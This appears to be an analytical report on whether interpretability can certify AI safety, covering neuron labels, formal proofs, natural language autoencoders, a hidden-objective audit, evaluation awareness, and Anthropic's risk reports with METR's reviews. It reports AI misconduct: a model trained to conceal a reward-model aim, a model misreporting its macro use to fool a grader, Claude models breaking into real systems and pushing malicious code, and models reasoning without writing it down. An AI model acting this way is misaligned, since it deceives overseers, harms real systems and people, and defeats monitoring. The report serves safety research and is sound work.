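In November, his colleagues published more detailed tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied a Qwen model built as a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those expert neurons raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text 95% of the time. The descriptions worked best for strong activations, and some neurons did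 have several unrelated functions.

These results are better than many researchers would have expected, and they make neurons look like a useful place to start an investigation. But a small average error is again little reassurance for certification. Comparison with random text is also an easy test, whereas an inspector would need to distinguish a dangerous use of a neuron from a similar harmless one.

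*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group of anonymous researchers called inneratom-ai, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error, and counted how many neurons each model needed per token. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Someone tracing a single step of the largest model would therefore have a lot to read, even if every neuron had a clear label. inneratom-ai had not yet tested the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

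*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports broader objections to the essay from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Cammarata's evidence also doesn't fully support his conclusion about superposition. As *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, a neuron having several meanings is different from a network having more features than dimensions. Even if each neuron had a single meaning, the activations passed between layers could still contain overlapping features, which an inspector would also have to account for.

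### What a proof can guarantee

A proof does not depend on anyone recognising a dangerous part. Engineers have proved properties of small networks for years. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of 300-neuron networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. One property was that the network's score for "clear of conflict" stayed within a set limit whenever the other aircraft was far away and much slower. The researchers could state this precisely because the inputs were a handful of numbers, such as distance and speed.

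Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding a network makes such proofs shorter. They trained one-layer transformers, very small relatives of today's language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. Four numbers from 0 to 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them, which counts as a proof and gives the exact accuracy. But each additional number multiplies the work by 64, and ten numbers would give more than a billion billion inputs.

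The trained networks mostly pay attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. A shorter proof can use this to limit how much attention the smaller numbers could attract and how far they could distort the answer, without running every input. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Checking every input showed an accuracy above 99.9%. For the same networks, a much shorter proof could guarantee only about 98%, and an even shorter one about 83%. Proofs based on a more faithful account of the mechanism gave tighter guarantees for their length.

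The looser guarantees come largely from small irregularities in the weights that don't fit any pattern that anyone has found. A short proof cannot examine each irregularity, so it has to assume the worst case for all of them. These worst-case errors add up from one step of the network's computation to the next. Gross and colleagues identify this accumulation as a key challenge for the approach. A deeper network has many more steps over which the errors can add up.

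Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, using networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Their new explanation led to a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier research gave no useful guarantee. Proof is therefore a good test of whether an explanation is as complete as it seems.

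All of these accuracy guarantees are averages. A model with a proved accuracy of 98% on 16.8 million inputs could still get more than 300,000 of them wrong, and the proof doesn't show which ones.

### Cheaper proofs and the meaning of "safe"

In 2026, AI sharply reduced the effort of proving things about ordinary software. It may do the same for neural networks, and a reliable program could check the proofs even if an untrusted AI found them. That would ease Olah's worry about relying on AI inspectors. But programmers can usually explain why their code works, and a proof can follow that explanation. A trained network may work partly through irregularities that have no short explanation, in which case even a better prover would not find a short proof.

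Someone also has to state what the proof should show. For a program that sorts a list, this takes one sentence: the output contains the same items as the input, in order. No comparable sentence exists for "the model never deliberately deceives its user". Researchers could train a second network to judge whether a text is deceptive and then prove that the model never produces text the second network would flag, but the guarantee would be only as good as the second network's judgement.

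Whether an AI agent's action does harm often depends on facts outside the AI model. The same instruction to transfer money can pay a supplier or a thief. To prove that no transfer does harm, researchers would need a formal model of the accounts, the people and their intentions, and the proof would hold only where that formal model was accurate.

Proving something about the software around the agent is easier. Engineers could try to verify that the program handling the agent's payments never sends more than a set amount, or never pays an account missing from an approved list. They could do this without understanding the network, though the agent could still waste the money it was allowed to spend.

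## What interpretability contributes to safety decisions now, and who thinks it is required

Warning signs are the easiest thing to establish by looking inside a model, and researchers have tested whether doing so helps auditors find them. Amodei's early evidence came from one such test, in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Anthropic's Claude a secret aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

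### The hidden-objective audit

The secret aim was to please the reward model, a program that scores a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained Claude on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught Claude to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal this. Claude also acted on biases left out of this further training, so it had learned the general aim as well as the individual biases.

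Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, and it failed. The successful teams used SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data, so it is hard to say how much the SAEs added. Bricken and colleagues later repeated the audit with AI agents as the auditors. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) report in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that those agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own training data but failed with one trained on text that left out the invented documents. The first SAE may have done little more than help the agents find those documents.

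The audit shows that a team with good access can find a planted flaw. But it covers only one flaw in one model, so it gives no detection rate for other models.

### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, built a tool that needs less help from the training data. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has the same purpose as an SAE but uses ordinary text in place of a dictionary of latents. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

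1. The verbaliser receives a single activation, *x*, and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only that description and produces its own estimate of the activation, *x̂*.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that bring *x̂* closer to *x*, and adjusts the reconstructor to make better use of them.

The researchers score the result by how much of the variation in the activations it reproduces, where *x̄* is the average activation:

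score = 1 − (average of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖²) / (average of ‖*x* − *x̄*‖²)

Guessing the average every time scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Plain copies of the model wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries of the text that led up to each activation. That brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The reconstructions therefore still miss at least a fifth of the variation, much as SAEs do.

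The score does not reward a description for being true, so the researchers looked for other evidence that the descriptions were meaningful. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 usually rhymed it with "rabbit", and the NLA's description mentioned rabbits before the model had started the next line. The researchers replaced the rabbits in the description with mice, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then changed its rhyme as intended about half the time.

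NLAs have also helped researchers investigate real faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA descriptions suggested the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to defective training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used macros in a program after being told not to, then added a line saying it had used none. Its written output gave no reason, but the NLA described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task.

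In the main test, an AI agent audited the same model that the four teams had studied. It succeeded if it established that the model had learned that its odd habits were documented reward-model biases. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, which agents with earlier tools could not do reliably. SAEs trained on the same general text picked up individual habits, such as the chocolate, but not the idea connecting them, and they did not reliably improve the agents' results.

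Two details weaken the result as support for certification. First, agents that could search only the early training text, which contained the invented documents, did well by searching for "reward model", and the NLA did not improve their results. Second, the result depended on the choice of layer. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but never reward models. The researchers chose an earlier layer because previous work on the same model had found the concept there. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have such work to rely on, and might find nothing wrong only because they had picked the wrong layer.

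### Mistakes in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain invented claims. Given a passage on Korean historical records, one NLA named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more reliable than details, and that statements repeated across neighbouring tokens were more often true. But they could check only statements about the input text, because nobody has an independent record of the model's reasoning. They advise reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

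A case with a rigged calculator shows why. The correct answer to a sum was 491, the tool returned 492, and Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Some of the NLA's descriptions referred to deception, which could have alarmed an auditor, but these appeared only when the model gave its answer. Earlier descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out 491 itself. A separate method for tracing causes inside the model supported this more innocent explanation.

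*How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more basic weakness. NLA training starts from another model's guesses about what an activation contains, and the researchers replaced those guesses with implausible ones. The resulting NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal NLA, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A certifier therefore cannot take a good reconstruction score as evidence that the descriptions are true.

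### Models that suspect a test

NLAs may be most useful for checking behavioural tests. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that someone is testing it. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the testers check whether it blackmails him. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about suspecting a test, but the NLA's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

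To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. Awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned it in writing. The threshold is low, and the same method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions (4%), though both were conversations about designing evaluations.

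Since nobody can observe what the model believes, the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. It tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell when they altered the activations to make the model more or less inclined to think it was being tested. But the measure is not calibrated, and on the blackmail test it missed suspicions that the model had stated outright. A low reading therefore can't show that the model took the test for real life, though a high one is still a good reason to distrust a clean test result.

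Altering activations in this way, known as steering, also lets testers reduce a model's suspicion that it is being tested and then repeat the evaluation. If the model behaves just as well, the original result deserves more trust. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses Anthropic's work on steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 to reduce its evaluation awareness as its motivating example of useful interpretability.

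A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A letter from the office of US Representative Casar quotes Anthropic's account of one case. Claude Mythos 5 correctly recognised that publishing a software package would be an attack if the environment were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation".

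### Anthropic's risk reports

Companies have begun to publish their safety arguments, so readers can see where they use interpretability. In February 2026, Anthropic released a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. To support the claim that the model could not undermine its own alignment assessment, the report cited "exploratory interpretability investigations" alongside other evidence, such as exercises with deliberately flawed models. The report used interpretability to make the behavioural results more trustworthy, not as separate proof that the model contained nothing dangerous. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report in March and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the assessment.

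Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is more elaborate. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside guide, explains that the report's 186 pages cover three kinds of catastrophic risk and that the argument about misalignment is the most formal. Anthropic builds that argument from eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere.

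Anthropic bases the second of these claims on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the current models, and the results of their alignment assessment. Internal evidence can contribute to such an assessment, as NLAs did for Opus 4.6. But none of the eight claims is that someone has inspected a model's parts and found no danger in them, and interpretability no longer has its own heading in the misalignment argument. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

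In October, METR published its own judgement of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that no conclusions changed.

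A safety argument based on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. The argument that a model is safe because of what it is disposed to do is the most like a certificate, and METR found that part inadequate.

### The case for and against requiring internal evidence

The main argument for requiring internal evidence, which Amodei made, is that a dangerous model may behave well whenever anyone tests it. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. By May 2025 he had changed his mind. He still accepted the criticism of behavioural tests, but thought people were holding them to a standard that interpretability could not meet either. In his view, superposition and the errors in current tools prevented confident conclusions even about a model that was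 not deceptive.

Nanda suggested that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He expected no current method to achieve this for systems far more capable than people, though he felt unable to predict what breakthroughs future AI researchers might make. In the meantime, he wanted several imperfect layers of defence. Developers could edit a model's written reasoning so that the model concludes it is not in a test, question many copies of the model separately and look for inconsistencies, or have a second model read the first one's reasoning. Interpretability would be another layer, valuable mainly because it might fail in different cases from the others.

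One reader replied with a way to avoid proving that nothing dangerous remains. If researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and discard the rest, along with any deception in it. Others objected that existing explanations cover far less, and that a reconstruction can carry over more of the model than its labels describe. The GPT-4 experiment by Gao and colleagues also suggests that a model running on a partial reconstruction would be considerably less capable.

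By December 2025, Nanda's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems on which it could measure progress, a change its negative results with SAEs had already suggested. Nanda, Engels and colleagues argue that researchers should choose problems that matter for the safe arrival of highly capable AI, focus on those where interpretability has an advantage, and check their progress with experiments. This is a sensible way to run a research team, but it offers little guidance on whether anyone should deploy a high-stakes system before the larger problem is solved.

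Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to explain models fully by splitting them into parts, but this had proved difficult. The team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating activations into text has gone better, and such tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, but he thinks safety work already needs interpretability, both to catch misbehaviour that a model does not put into words and to investigate its causes. This is a much weaker requirement than having to explain a model completely before anyone may use it.

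Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They argued that large neural networks are complex systems, so nobody should expect to reduce their behaviour to an understandable account of small parts. On this view, better dictionaries and more staff will not make the programme succeed. Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* lists their article among the critiques and estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people work on this research.

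Hendrycks and Hiscott accept looking inside models but prefer to start from patterns spread across many neurons. This approach, called representation engineering, includes some kinds of probing and steering. An NLA also describes a whole activation without first dividing it into parts. The critics and the company teams have therefore come closer in practice than the article's title suggests, though they still disagree about whether small mechanisms are worth studying.

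### How far a track record can go

A long record of good behaviour is most informative when the task is familiar, conditions are stable and a single failure would be tolerable. Measured failure rates can change greatly with the conditions. After the four break-ins, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other incident as serious. That could be presented as a failure rate below one in 100 million. By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. For those runs, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given the model internet access, and Anthropic's usual security safeguards were off.

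The two rates are not comparable, because most of the 481 million transcripts gave the model little opportunity to do this kind of damage. An agent with more freedom will meet more situations like those in the 43 runs, and an average over past use would hardly reflect them. The failures were also difficult to find. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the earliest of the four break-ins, which happened in January and was found only in August.

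Written reasoning has partly made up for the limits of watching behaviour, since it can reveal a plan before the model acts, but it is becoming less dependable. One supporting claim in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report was that its models had limited ability to reason without writing it down. By December, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Training can make this worse if it rewards reasoning for looking good. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, draws attention to how much of Claude's reasoning Anthropic had exposed to grading.

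This also weakens the reassurance that METR took from limited capabilities. Testers measure those capabilities through behaviour, so a model that can do more without writing it down can more easily hide what it can do. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence before anyone talks about verifying safety claims.

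A dispute over the AISI tests shows where internal evidence could help. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the same kind of scenario. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested caused the improvement. Either cause would reduce the number of attacks, so counting them cannot settle the dispute. Researchers could replay the scenario in isolation while steering the newer models away from suspecting a test. If the attacks returned, better training could not be the whole explanation. If they did not, the researchers would still have to show that the steering had removed the suspicion itself and not just the signs of it that their tools can detect.
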